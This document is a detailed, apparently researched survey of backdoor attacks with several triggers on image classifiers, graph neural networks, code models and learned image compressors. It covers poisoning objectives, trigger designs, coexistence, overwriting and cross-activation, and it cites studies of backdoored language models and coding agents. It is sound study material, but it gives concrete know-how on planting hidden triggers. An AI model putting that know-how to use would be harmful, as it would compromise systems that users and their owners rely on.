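# Backdoor attacks with several triggers on graph neural networks, code models and learned image compression

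## What a backdoor is, and the three kinds of model concerned

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose beforehand. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. The attacker also chooses a target, the output they want when the trigger is present, such as a wrong label, a program with an extra statement, or a badly damaged image. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The condition is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a reviewer can't find it by reading the code.

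Researchers first worked out how to put several triggers into a single image classifier, and have since tried it on three other kinds of model. Graph neural networks classify things joined by links, such as accounts joined by payments or atoms joined by bonds. Neural code models learn from source code. Learned image compressors do the same job as JPEG, but with trained components. The same few definitions cover most of what an attacker does to all three.

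Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. Suppose a road-sign classifier without a backdoor gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs right, and a backdoored copy gets 945. Clean accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%, a difference a buyer would attribute to chance. A tester then adds the trigger to 200 photographs of stop signs, and the copy labels 188 of them as speed limits, the attacker's target, so the attack success rate is 94%. Both numbers are needed, because a broken model that labelled every photograph a speed limit would have a success rate of 100%.

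### Origin in image classifiers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines what a dishonest supplier of neural networks could do without being caught. Training a large network was expensive, so people paid a cloud provider to do it, or downloaded a finished model and adapted it. The customer specifies the network's architecture, receives the weights and checks accuracy on private data, so the supplier has to return a network that passes that check.

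An attacker who could choose the architecture would use one network for the task, a second to detect the trigger, and a final layer to switch between them. The customer fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to train a single ordinary network to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues showed that this works on handwritten digits. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and the wrong digit the model should output when a small mark is present. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the models failed to output the attacker's target on at most 0.09% of marked digits.

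Three models trained on American traffic signs, each backdoored with a different sticker, classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. In one of the three, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a customer might well have noticed by checking each class separately.

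They then replaced the last layers of a backdoored American sign model and trained the new layers on clean Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model would. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while one built from a clean American model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, lowering accuracy but no longer producing a chosen label. The earlier layers, which retraining had not changed, still contained neurons that responded only to the trigger.

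Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model without a backdoor gets them wrong. The usual distinction is when the attacker does the work. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, point out that an adversarial attack normally searches for a new alteration for each input at test time, which takes computation and access to the model, whereas a trigger is known in advance or quick to generate. This distinction isn't always clear, because researchers have also found single "universal" alterations that fool a model without a backdoor on many images. The source of the weakness still differs, because an attacker using a universal alteration has to accept whatever pattern works, while a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern and builds the weakness to fit it. Gu and colleagues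 expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were prevented, because they saw treating inputs with a particular property specially as part of what a neural network is for.

### Two ways in

In data poisoning, the attacker only adds or alters training examples, and the victim trains the model. Code models are an obvious target because so much of their training data comes from public sources. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who publishes repositories, submits changes to popular projects and posts snippets on forums, but has no access to the victim's private data or systems.

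The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry a trigger. Experiments commonly use rates of 5% or 10%, which would be hard for an outsider to reach in a very large dataset. For large language models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the model and its training set. This result may not hold for small graph networks.

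Alternatively, the attacker can change a model's weights before publishing it or passing it on, either by fine-tuning the model (training it further) or by editing the weights directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted working backdoors in language-model agents by editing fewer than ten neurons, without training the model. This kind of attack requires a place in the supply chain, which may not be hard to get. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. *Ghost Hunt* raises the question of whether one of them might also carry a backdoor, but this is hypothetical.

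The original BadNets experiments fall between the two. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors with poisoned examples, but they assumed an attacker who also ran the training, and in some cases they had to adjust the training settings for the attack to work. Their success rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of what an outsider could achieve by only adding poisoned examples to someone else's dataset.

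### The training objective

Most of these attacks, by either route, come down to training on a mixture. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of attacks on graph networks, set out the recipe in a form that applies well beyond graphs. The attacker takes a fraction γ of the training examples (γ is the poisoning rate), inserts the trigger t into each input x, and replaces the correct output y with the target, y_t. Training then looks for the weights θ that make the model's average error on the whole mixture as small as possible. Splitting that average into its clean and triggered parts gives

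(1 − γ) × average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over clean examples + γ × average of ℓ(f_θ(x + t), y_t) over triggered examples

where f_θ is the model, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong output) and "x + t" stands for the input with the trigger in it.

The clean term keeps the model useful, and the triggered term plants the backdoor. A victim of data poisoning minimises both without knowing that the triggered one exists. The two terms rarely conflict, because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so one set of weights can satisfy both. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues made sure that no clean image contained their trigger mark by checking that the spot where they put it was dark in all of them.

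The formula also accounts for the trade-off they measured as the poisoning rate rose. Errors on triggered digits fell and errors on clean digits rose, as expected when γ moves weight from one term to the other. An attacker who controls the training can set that balance directly, and can also replace the wrong-label objective in the triggered term with a different one. Each additional trigger adds a term, and all the terms have to share the same model weights.

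### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join them. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it, such as an account's age and turnover. A graph neural network updates these lists in rounds, one per layer, by mixing each node's list with those of its neighbours. Researchers call this message passing. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, slightly simplified, one round is

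new h_v = σ( W · φ( h_v, { h_u : u is a neighbour of v } ) )

Here h_v is the current list for node v. The function φ combines it with the neighbours' lists, for instance by averaging them. W is a table of learned weights, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. After one round, a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after K rounds it reflects every node up to K edges away.

In node classification, the model then labels each node from its own final list, for example marking accounts in a payment network as honest or fraudulent. In whole-graph classification, it combines all the lists into one and uses the result to label the graph, for example marking a molecule as toxic or harmless. Some models instead classify edges or predict missing ones.

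A data set for whole-graph classification is a collection of separate graphs, such as molecules, so a trigger placed in one graph cannot affect how the model classifies another. In node classification, the examples are often nodes, such as accounts, in a single large graph. A trigger attached near one account can affect every account within K edges, including some the attacker had no interest in, and two triggers placed close together will act on some of the same nodes.

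The following examples of what an attacker could gain are hypothetical. A fraud ring could attach the trigger to its accounts so that the model classifies them as honest, or a supplier could get a dangerous compound past an automated screen. Yang and colleagues give the example of a compromised recommendation system that shows users false or harmful content.

### Neural code models

Some code models classify source code with labels such as "defective" or "not defective". Others generate code by translating a program into another language, repairing it, or writing a new one from a description. An attacker wants a backdoored classifier to return a chosen label, and a backdoored generator to return a changed program, typically the correct output with a statement added that the user did not ask for.

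Ye and colleagues state the attacker's goals for both cases together. On clean inputs, the backdoored model should do about as well as a clean model. On triggered inputs, it should produce the target with at least some high probability, such as 0.9. The poisoned examples should also be hard for people and automated tools to detect. For code, unlike images, the triggered program must still do exactly what the original did, because running the tests would expose a trigger that changed the program's function.

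In their experiments, across five tasks and six programming languages, a 5% poisoning rate often gave attack success rates above 93%, with less than a 1% drop in performance on the models' main tasks. Researchers measure a classifier's performance by its accuracy, but for generators they often use CodeBLEU, a score for how closely the output resembles a reference program. Adding a single statement to the output may not change that score much.

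An attacker could use a backdoored defect detector to get flawed code through review by putting the trigger in the code. With a backdoored generator, the victim's own tool would introduce the flaw. Ye and colleagues' results for both models come from laboratory experiments.

### Learned image compressors

A learned compressor has three trained parts. The encoder turns an image x into a grid of numbers, which the system rounds to get ŷ. The entropy model estimates how probable each rounded value is, and a standard coding procedure uses those estimates to write the file, giving more probable values shorter codes. A value with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a value with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The decoder then rebuilds an image x̂ from ŷ.

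Training has to balance a small file against a faithful picture. The loss, as Yu and colleagues give it, is

L = R + λD

The rate R is −log₂ p(ŷ), the file size in bits implied by the entropy model's probabilities. The distortion D is the squared difference between x and x̂, summed over the pixels. The constant λ weights distortion against rate, so a larger λ gives better pictures and bigger files.

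Learned image compression uses no labels, since the correct output for an image is the image itself. That makes data poisoning awkward, and Yu and colleagues changed the model's weights instead. "Clean accuracy" also has no obvious meaning here, so two measurements on clean images replace it. Bits per pixel is the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels, so a million-pixel image stored in 500,000 bits has a value of 0.5. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how close the decoded image is to the original, with higher values meaning closer. Success on triggered images is also a matter of degree, measured by how much the file grows or how much the image quality drops.

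Yu and colleagues fine-tuned only the encoder and left the entropy model and decoder unchanged. The encoder alone can inflate the file, by outputting values to which the entropy model assigns low probability, or ruin the picture, by outputting the wrong values. An attacker could run up someone's storage and bandwidth bills, or destroy particular images and leave the rest intact. Yu and colleagues also targeted programs that use the decompressed image, so that a face-recognition or scene-labelling program would misread it. These too are scenarios backed by experiments.

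### Recorded incidents

General news searches for 2025 and 2026 found demonstrations of planted backdoors but no recorded attack on any of the three kinds of model. The search terms did not include graph networks or compressors, so the result is weaker for those two. Even for code models, a lack of reports is weak evidence, because a backdoored model passes its owner's ordinary tests.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the nearest thing to a real case. It found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) had already classed an earlier report of the same pattern as an AI incident, and called the intent speculative. From outside, this looks much like a backdoor, because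 innocuous words in the prompt lead to worse code. But CrowdStrike did not think anyone had planned it. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes the company as saying that the model may have picked up the association unintentionally from politically slanted training. If so, the case falls outside the definition, because there was no attacker and no chosen target.

Demonstrations suggest that an attack on a code-writing model would be cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, used ten poisoned examples to make a downloadable model write exploitable code, in about an hour and for under $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as two ways to make coding agents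 act maliciously. Microsoft, where Zeng and colleagues work, has not seen anyone use their neuron-editing attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, thought the work was a good reason to prepare, but he told ITPro that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*).

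## Ways of combining several triggers, as first tested on image classifiers

The term "multi-trigger" covers both attacks in which each trigger works by itself and attacks that need every trigger to be present. The triggers may share a target or have one each, and in one well-known scheme the attacker varies a single pattern. Recent papers often use the term more narrowly. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) and *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026), both about protecting deployed classifiers, use it for several different triggers that each lead to the same label. A high success rate for that arrangement doesn't show that the others would work.

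### One pattern, several targets

A one-to-N attack uses one trigger pattern and N targets. The attacker picks the target by changing some value of the pattern, such as its strength. Write T(x, c) for the image x with the pattern added at value c. The attacker chooses N values c_1, …, c_N and N targets y_1, …, y_N, and wants a model f for which

f(T(x, c_j)) = y_j for every j from 1 to N

With N = 1 this is an ordinary backdoor. Training works as before, except that the label on each poisoned image depends on the value used in it.

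Xue, He, Wang and Liu introduced the scheme in *One-to-N & N-to-One* (2020). *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes the scheme's trigger as a small square in the corner of the image, whose pixels change by different amounts for different targets. The model therefore has to learn to detect how much the pixels have changed, as well as whether the square is there.

*Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* provides separate evidence that a trigger's strength affects how a model responds. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, the best attack trained at a single opacity had a success rate of only 10.61% at its worst test opacity. Training on a mixture of opaque and faint triggers raised that figure to 92.77%. So a model doesn't automatically respond to a faint trigger as it does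 to a strong one, and a one-to-N attack relies on that difference.

A trigger's position can also select the target. In *One-to-N Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Spherical Trigger*, Shan, Lian and Wang (2025) used a small sphere as the trigger to attack models that classify three-dimensional shapes made of points. They varied the sphere's position but kept its radius fixed, because changes in size would have made the trigger easier to notice. Success rates reached 100% in some tests.

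Hou and colleagues re-ran the original image version with four targets. Its success rate was 99.61% on handwritten digits, 87.35% on CIFAR-10, 76.34% on German traffic signs and 88.20% on ten classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Hou and colleagues have a competing method, did not have the original code, and warn that their settings may differ from the original ones. When they shrank the CIFAR-10 images and padded them back to full size, success fell to 12.91%, which is plausible for a trigger that depends on exact pixel values in one corner.

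### All the triggers at once

An N-to-one attack has N triggers, t_1 to t_N, and one target, y_t. If y is the correct label, the attacker wants

f(x + t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N) = y_t

f(x + any incomplete set of the triggers) = y

Someone who stumbled on one of the triggers would then see nothing unusual. Researchers later adapted both this scheme and one-to-N to graphs.

Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, used three triggers, each a short binary message hidden in the red, green or blue channel of an image. They made three copies of each image they poisoned, put one trigger in each copy, and gave all three the target label.

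In this scheme, none of the poisoned images contained all three triggers, and none paired a single trigger with the correct label. The training objective therefore did not penalise the model for responding to one trigger alone, and the poisoned images encouraged it to do so. The scheme seems to depend on using few enough poisoned images that the model learns each trigger only weakly, while the three together are still enough to change the label.

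The results fit that account. On CIFAR-10, all three triggers together had an average success rate of 90.22%, but any one alone still produced the target about 25% of the time. When Xue and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% in a further experiment with longer hidden messages, success with all three triggers rose from 22.78% to 98.22%, but success with only one also rose, from 12.78% to 70.56%. An attacker who wants the full set to work reliably therefore loses much of the secrecy that motivated the scheme. With two triggers instead of three, the gap was wider, at about 14% for one and 86.65% for both. The trained models therefore only approximate the formulas above.

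The same team also gave each colour channel its own target. These triggers are independent because each works alone. On CIFAR-10, average success was between 93% and 95% for the three channels, and clean accuracy fell by 1.26 percentage points.

### Several triggers for each of several targets

Hou and colleagues combine several targets with spare triggers. Their M-to-N attack has N targets and M triggers for each, so M × N triggers in all. If t_{k,j} is the j-th trigger for target y_k, and G(x, t) is the image x with trigger t hidden in it, the requirement is

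f(G(x, t_{k,j})) = y_k for every k from 1 to N and every j from 1 to M

In one imagined attack, a thief is in a building where face recognition controls access to each manager's office. The thief needs to pass as several managers and wants a second trigger for each in case a defence destroys the first.

Each trigger is a greyscale copy of an ordinary training image from the target class. One neural network hides the trigger inside another image. A second network is trained to recover it, so the first has to leave enough of the trigger in place. A third is trained to tell poisoned images from clean ones, so the first also has to hide the trigger well. In a test with four targets on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 11.08% without the recovery step and 99.36% with it.

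With ten triggers for each of five targets, 50 in total, the attack success rate was 99.88% on CIFAR-10, 99.77% on traffic signs and 95.49% on digits. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about a percentage point of a clean model's. With ten triggers and a single target, a poisoning rate of 2% was enough for more than 95% success. On CIFAR-10, that rate means 1,000 poisoned images, or 100 per trigger.

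The fifty triggers are pictures of the target classes, which the model is learning to recognise anyway. A hidden picture of a truck, for example, has some of the features of a truck. Hou and colleagues give this overlap as a reason the attack works. It also makes the result weaker evidence about how many unrelated patterns one model can hold.

### Parallel, sequential and hybrid poisoning

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024; revised October 2025) classifies attacks by how the triggers get into the training data. It describes several attackers, perhaps unaware of each other, who each poison part of the same data set, although one attacker could do all the poisoning.

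In parallel poisoning, m triggers go into m separate groups of images, and the victim trains on everything at once. Suppose the groups are equal in size, tr_k(x) is the image x with trigger k in it, and y_k is the target. The training objective for a single backdoor then becomes

(1 − γ) × average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over clean images + (γ/m) × sum over k of [average of ℓ(f_θ(tr_k(x)), y_k) over images with trigger k]

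If the poisoning rate γ stays the same, each new trigger reduces the weight of the others in training.

In sequential poisoning, the triggers arrive one after another, and training resumes each time from where it stopped:

θ_{k+1} = the weights reached by starting from θ_k and training on D_{k+1}

where D_{k+1} is a data set that includes images with trigger k+1. This resembles what happens when someone downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on data that a different attacker has poisoned.

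Hybrid poisoning puts all the triggers into the same image, one on top of another, and gives it one target:

x_h = tr_m(… tr_2(tr_1(x)) …)

Li and colleagues blended in each new trigger at 25%, keeping the existing image at 75%. If this is taken literally, after four steps the first trigger makes up about 10.5% of the final image, the last 25%, and the original picture about 32%. A hybrid resembles an N-to-one attack, but the model trains on the full combination without any requirement that incomplete combinations fail.

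### Ten triggers in one model

For the parallel experiments, Li and colleagues took ten triggers from earlier work, including a single altered pixel, the checkerboard stamp from BadNets, a faint pattern blended over the whole image, sinusoidal stripes, a colour filter and a slight warping of the image. Another, called Dynamic, changes to suit each image. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) and two vision transformers (ViT-Small and ViT-Base) on CIFAR-10. They used three rules for labelling the poisoned images. The first gave every image the same target class, the second gave each image the class after its true one (the first class if its true class was the last), and the third used a random target.

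CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a total poisoning rate of 10% means 5,000 poisoned images, or 500 for each trigger. At 0.2%, each trigger has ten poisoned images. The success rates below are averaged over triggers and architectures.

| Poisoning rate | Images per trigger | Shared target | Next class | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
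| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

Clean accuracy was between 95% and 96.2% in every row. The averages don't show how widely the triggers' success rates varied at the bottom of the table. With ten images each and a shared target, Dynamic still succeeded 90.28% of the time, while a smoothing trigger succeeded 1.81% of the time.

The next-class rule did worst as images became scarce. Li and colleagues suspect that the changing labels create overlaps within and between triggers, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Under this rule the model has to recognise the true class and then output the next one, so each trigger involves ten associations instead of one, and ten poisoned images provide about one per class. The differences between architectures fit this explanation. At the 10% rate, mean success under the next-class rule was 78.5% for ResNet-18,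 whose clean accuracy was 90.7%, and 93.8% for ViT-Small, whose clean accuracy was 98.3%. With a shared target, where the true class doesn't matter, all four architectures averaged about 98% or 99%. Success also depends on which class is mapped to which, and *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues, raised the success rate of attacks with several targets by optimising this mapping.

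The paper defines the random rule only as a random draw from the list of classes. If every image had its own draw, the trigger would carry no information about the label, and the success rate on CIFAR-10 could not be much above 10%. Several triggers scored above 99%, so the targets must have been fixed in advance. The simplest way would be to draw one target for each trigger.

The results for two of the triggers support that reading. Adv is an altered version of the BadNets checkerboard, so the two look alike. Both succeeded almost every time when they shared a target, but with random targets their success rates were 51.6% and 41.8%. These add up to 93.4%, and the sum was between 90% and 96% on each of the four architectures. Such a sum would be expected if the two had different targets and the model often failed to distinguish them, since an image assigned to one target can't count as a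 success for the other. The individual percentages are rough. They match fractions of about 90 test images per trigger (43.01%, for instance, is 40 out of 93), so differences of a few points under this rule mean little.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with five triggers on 26,000 larger photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. At a 10% poisoning rate, success averaged about 80% for the shared and random targets and 60% for the next-class rule. The Trojan trigger succeeded between 27% and 33% of the time under all three ways of choosing targets. At a 1% poisoning rate, patterns that covered the whole image did much better than small marks. With a shared target, the blended pattern succeeded 65% of the time and the checkerboard 8%.

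### Coexistence

Li and colleagues use "coexistence" to mean that several triggers all keep working in one model. For their most direct evidence, they compared ten ResNet-18 models, each with one trigger, to a single model with all ten. Mean attack success was 97.96% for the separate models and 97.95% for the combined one, and clean accuracy was 93.11% and 92.88%, respectively. Every model had a total poisoning rate of 10%, so the triggers in the combined model did as well on average with a tenth as many poisoned images each.

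This shows that one model can learn ten triggers, but it would not reveal mild interference between them, because almost every success rate was already close to 100% and the ten triggers shared a target, which is the easiest case. The comparison also covers only the 10% rate. At 0.2% there are no single-trigger results to compare with the combined ones, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse comes from interference and how much from having only ten images. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to differences in the strength of the triggers.

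In a better-controlled test, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*) planted seven attacks at once on CIFAR-10 and six on German traffic signs. Each attack had a different target and kept the poisoning rate it had when used alone. The models learned all the attacks fairly well, with a small loss of clean accuracy. Some success rates fell, but others rose. On the traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger that failed completely by itself succeeded more than 90% of the time when the other attacks were present. The reason is unclear.

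Several triggers can coexist in language models as well as in image models. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), three trigger phrases planted together in language models each had a success rate within about two percentage points of the rate when planted alone.

Several triggers may be able to coexist because the model represents them separately. Li and colleagues plotted ResNet-18's internal representations of poisoned images in two dimensions. With shared or random targets, the images formed a separate cluster for each trigger. With the next-class rule, they formed no meaningful clusters, although most of those triggers still worked at the 10% rate. Separate clusters may therefore help, but they can't be necessary. Coexistence also matters for defence, since none of the removal methods Li and colleagues tried could fully remove all ten triggers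 from a model.

### Overwriting

Triggers planted one after another did much worse. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and introduced a new trigger every ten epochs (passes through the training data). The single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after they planted the BadNets checkerboard, and to 2.48% after they planted the Trojan trigger. Almost all the other triggers also weakened as later ones were added.

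This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the procedure. According to its formulas, each new data set keeps the poisoned images from the previous stages, so the model should still be trained on the single-pixel trigger and its target while it learns the next one. By the last stage, the training data would look much like those of the parallel experiment, where the triggers coexisted. Overwriting would be easier to explain if each stage contained only the newest trigger's images, because neural networks often lose associations they are no longer trained on. That would also match the case of a downloaded model, since a person who fine-tunes it doesn't normally have the first attacker's data.

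Other work has also found overwriting, and suggests that it depends on the backdoors' targets. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Earlier research in that setting had found that a new backdoor can preserve an old one if both have the same target. *Coward* found that planting a distinct backdoor strongly suppresses the previous one. The effect is reliable enough that the team built a detector on it. The server plants a harmless backdoor and flags as suspect any participant whose training erases it.

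Timing matters a lot to an attacker. Ten triggers planted in the same data set can all work, but a trigger in a published model may stop working once someone else trains that model on their own poisoned data.

### Cross-activation

Cross-activation is the opposite kind of interference, in which one trigger sets off or revives a backdoor planted with another. The clearest case in the sequential experiment involves Trojan and Dynamic, two triggers generated by optimisation. Li and colleagues report that Trojan activated Dynamic with a success rate of 93.66%, and that Dynamic activated Trojan with a success rate of 79.18%. These figures appear to follow the order of planting. If so, the model responded to Dynamic before it had trained on any images containing that trigger.

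The paper's figures for BadNets probably show how well its checkerboard trigger worked after each later stage of training. The paper presents them as the success rates of seven triggers that could activate BadNets, starting with BadNets itself: 100%, 100%, 100%, 56%, 45%, 100% and 38.51%. But it also says that planting Dynamic raised BadNets' own success from 45% back to 100%, and those two numbers are adjacent in the list. On this reading, BadNets faded and then recovered when the model trained on a similar pattern. This is still interference, but it is different from one trigger activating another's backdoor.

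The hybrid experiments gave weaker and less stable effects. Li and colleagues combined BadNets, Dynamic, Nash (the colour filter) and WaNet (the warp). The hybrid itself succeeded at least 90% of the time. Early in training, Nash alone reached 96.70% and WaNet alone 45.81%, but they had fallen to 52.86% and 21.37% by the end. The model also responded temporarily to two triggers that were not in the hybrid, the blended pattern and the sinusoidal stripes. Stacking order had little effect on the hybrid's success, but triggers applied earlier tended to work less well on their own. Blending makes earlier triggers fainter, which would produce this effect without any interaction inside the model. Li and colleagues describe Dynamic inconsistently, in one place as working poorly within a hybrid and in another as the most resistant to interference.

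Because of cross-activation, a high success rate for all ten triggers doesn't prove that the model learned ten separate backdoors. When similar triggers share a target, the poisoned images for one can help the model learn the others. This may partly explain Dynamic's 90.28% success rate with only ten poisoned images of its own. With random targets at the same poisoning rate, its success rate dropped to 53.89%.

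### Three tentative explanations

Li and colleagues suggest three reasons why triggers interact. The first, representational dominance, is that a conspicuous trigger such as the BadNets checkerboard strongly influences training and suppresses fainter ones such as the warp. The second, shared feature representation, is that similar triggers rely on some of the same neurons, so training on one changes the model's response to another. The third, parametric memory, is that traces of a suppressed trigger remain in the weights, and training on a related pattern can bring the trigger back.

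The ideas are compatible, and each fits some of the results. Shared neurons would explain the results for Trojan and Dynamic, and leftover traces would explain the recovery of BadNets. But Li and colleagues present these ideas as preliminary and leave a full theory to future work. For example, they did not disable the neurons that two triggers are supposed to share and check whether both triggers stopped working. Dominance is especially hard to judge from the sequential experiment because results are reported for only one order of planting. The single-pixel trigger may have been so easy to overwrite because it is faint or because it was planted early, and only a run with the order reversed would show which.

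## What a trigger looks like in a graph and in a program

A trigger for an image classifier can be a patch of pixels in one corner. A graph has no fixed position for such a patch, because the order in which a file lists the nodes is arbitrary and graphs in the same data set can differ in size. The text of a program has an order, but most random changes to it would stop the program from running. Attackers therefore had to find other patterns that graph and code models would learn and victims would overlook.

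### A fixed subgraph

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses a small pattern of connections as the trigger in an attack on models that classify whole graphs. To insert a trigger with t nodes, the attacker picks t of the graph's nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with the pattern, adding no new nodes. The attacker generates the pattern once and uses it in every poisoned graph.

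Besides its size, the pattern has a density, the share of possible connections that are present. With e edges among t nodes, the density is

ρ = 2e / (t(t − 1))

Four nodes form six pairs, so a four-node trigger with three edges has a density of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues generated the trigger by randomly connecting each pair of nodes with probability ρ. A fully connected subgraph would be easier to describe, but a defender could search for it. They also tried two methods that generate triggers resembling natural networks, but these worked less well. A model learns a trigger most easily when nothing in the clean data looks like it, so a more natural trigger is harder to learn.

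One data set contains 1,481 graphs from Twitter. Each graph consists of an account, its followers and the accounts it follows, and the model labels the central account as fake or genuine. When the trigger had 30% as many nodes as the average graph, the model gave the target label to 90% of the triggered graphs from the other class, and clean accuracy fell by three percentage points.

A trigger that covers 30% of a graph's nodes is large. The average graph has 63 nodes, so the trigger takes up about 19, and the attacker has to control whether each of the 171 pairs among them is connected. A fraudster would need control over much of an account's neighbourhood to do this. The experiment also favoured a structural trigger, because each node's only feature was its number of connections, so the model had little besides structure to learn from.

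### A subgraph fitted to each input

*Graph Backdoor*, by Xi, Pang and colleagues, was released in 2020, the same year as Zhang and colleagues' attack. It replaced the fixed pattern with a generator, a small neural network that produces a different subgraph for each input. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), which tests a defence against this attack, describes two generators trained together, one for the subgraph's connections and one for its node features. The generator stays the same across inputs, so "trigger" here means a learned rule for making subgraphs.

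Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches on OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 scientific papers joined by citations. The model sorts the papers into 40 subject areas, so this is node classification, and the attacker attaches a three-node trigger to a paper instead of rewiring existing nodes. With 80 poisoned papers, Xi and colleagues' generator succeeded 37.4% of the time, and two versions of the fixed subgraph succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. With 2,400 poisoned papers, the figures were 94.8% for the generator and 75.5% and 85.9% for the fixed subgraphs. (A second table in the same paper gives 61.0% and 70.8% for the fixed subgraphs in what should be the same setting.)

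Neither design accounted for homophily, the tendency of connected nodes in most real networks to be alike. Papers tend to cite papers on similar subjects, and people tend to befriend people like themselves. A generated trigger node might have features unlike those of any paper near it. When Dai and colleagues removed the 10% of edges whose two ends were least alike, the success rate of Xi and colleagues' attack fell from 94.8% to 1.4%.

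Their own attack therefore trains the generator to make triggers that resemble their surroundings. If sim(u, v) is the cosine similarity between the features of nodes u and v, they require

sim(u, v) ≥ T for every edge (u, v) inside the trigger or joining it to the attacked node

where T is a threshold chosen for each data set.

### The two-level optimisation

The attacker wants a trigger that works on the model the victim will eventually train, but that model doesn't exist yet. Changing the trigger generator also changes the poisoned data, which changes the trained model and therefore how well the trigger works. Dai and colleagues therefore nest one optimisation inside another, training a surrogate for the victim's model and improving the generator against it.

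Write G_i for the part of the graph that affects the model's prediction for node i, g_i for the trigger that the generator makes for that node, and G_i + g_i for the result of attaching it. The lower level trains the surrogate f_s as a victim would train a model on the poisoned graph, by choosing its weights to minimise

(sum over labelled nodes of ℓ(f_s(G_i), y_i)) + (sum over poisoned nodes of ℓ(f_s(G_i + g_i), y_t))

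This is the usual backdoor mixture of a clean term and a triggered term. The upper level then chooses the generator's weights to minimise

(sum over all nodes of ℓ(f_s(G_i + g_i), y_t)) + β × (sum over trigger edges of max(0, T − sim(u, v)))

where f_s is now the surrogate that the lower level produced. The first sum falls as more triggered nodes receive the target label. It covers every node in the training graph, because the attacker wants a generator that will also work on nodes that join later. The other sum penalises edges between dissimilar nodes. If T were 0.5, an edge with similarity 0.3 would add 0.2 to the sum, and an edge with similarity 0.6 would add nothing. The constant β sets how much disguise matters relative to success.

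The procedure begins with the choice of nodes to poison. Dai and colleagues train an ordinary graph network on the clean data, group the nodes of each non-target class into clusters by their internal representations, and look for nodes that are typical of their cluster. They also prefer nodes with few connections, since a wrong label on a well-connected node can spoil predictions for its neighbours and give the attack away. (The paper says to take the nodes with the highest scores on a formula that adds distance from the cluster's centre to number of connections. That would pick the opposite kind of node, so "highest" is probably a slip for "lowest".)

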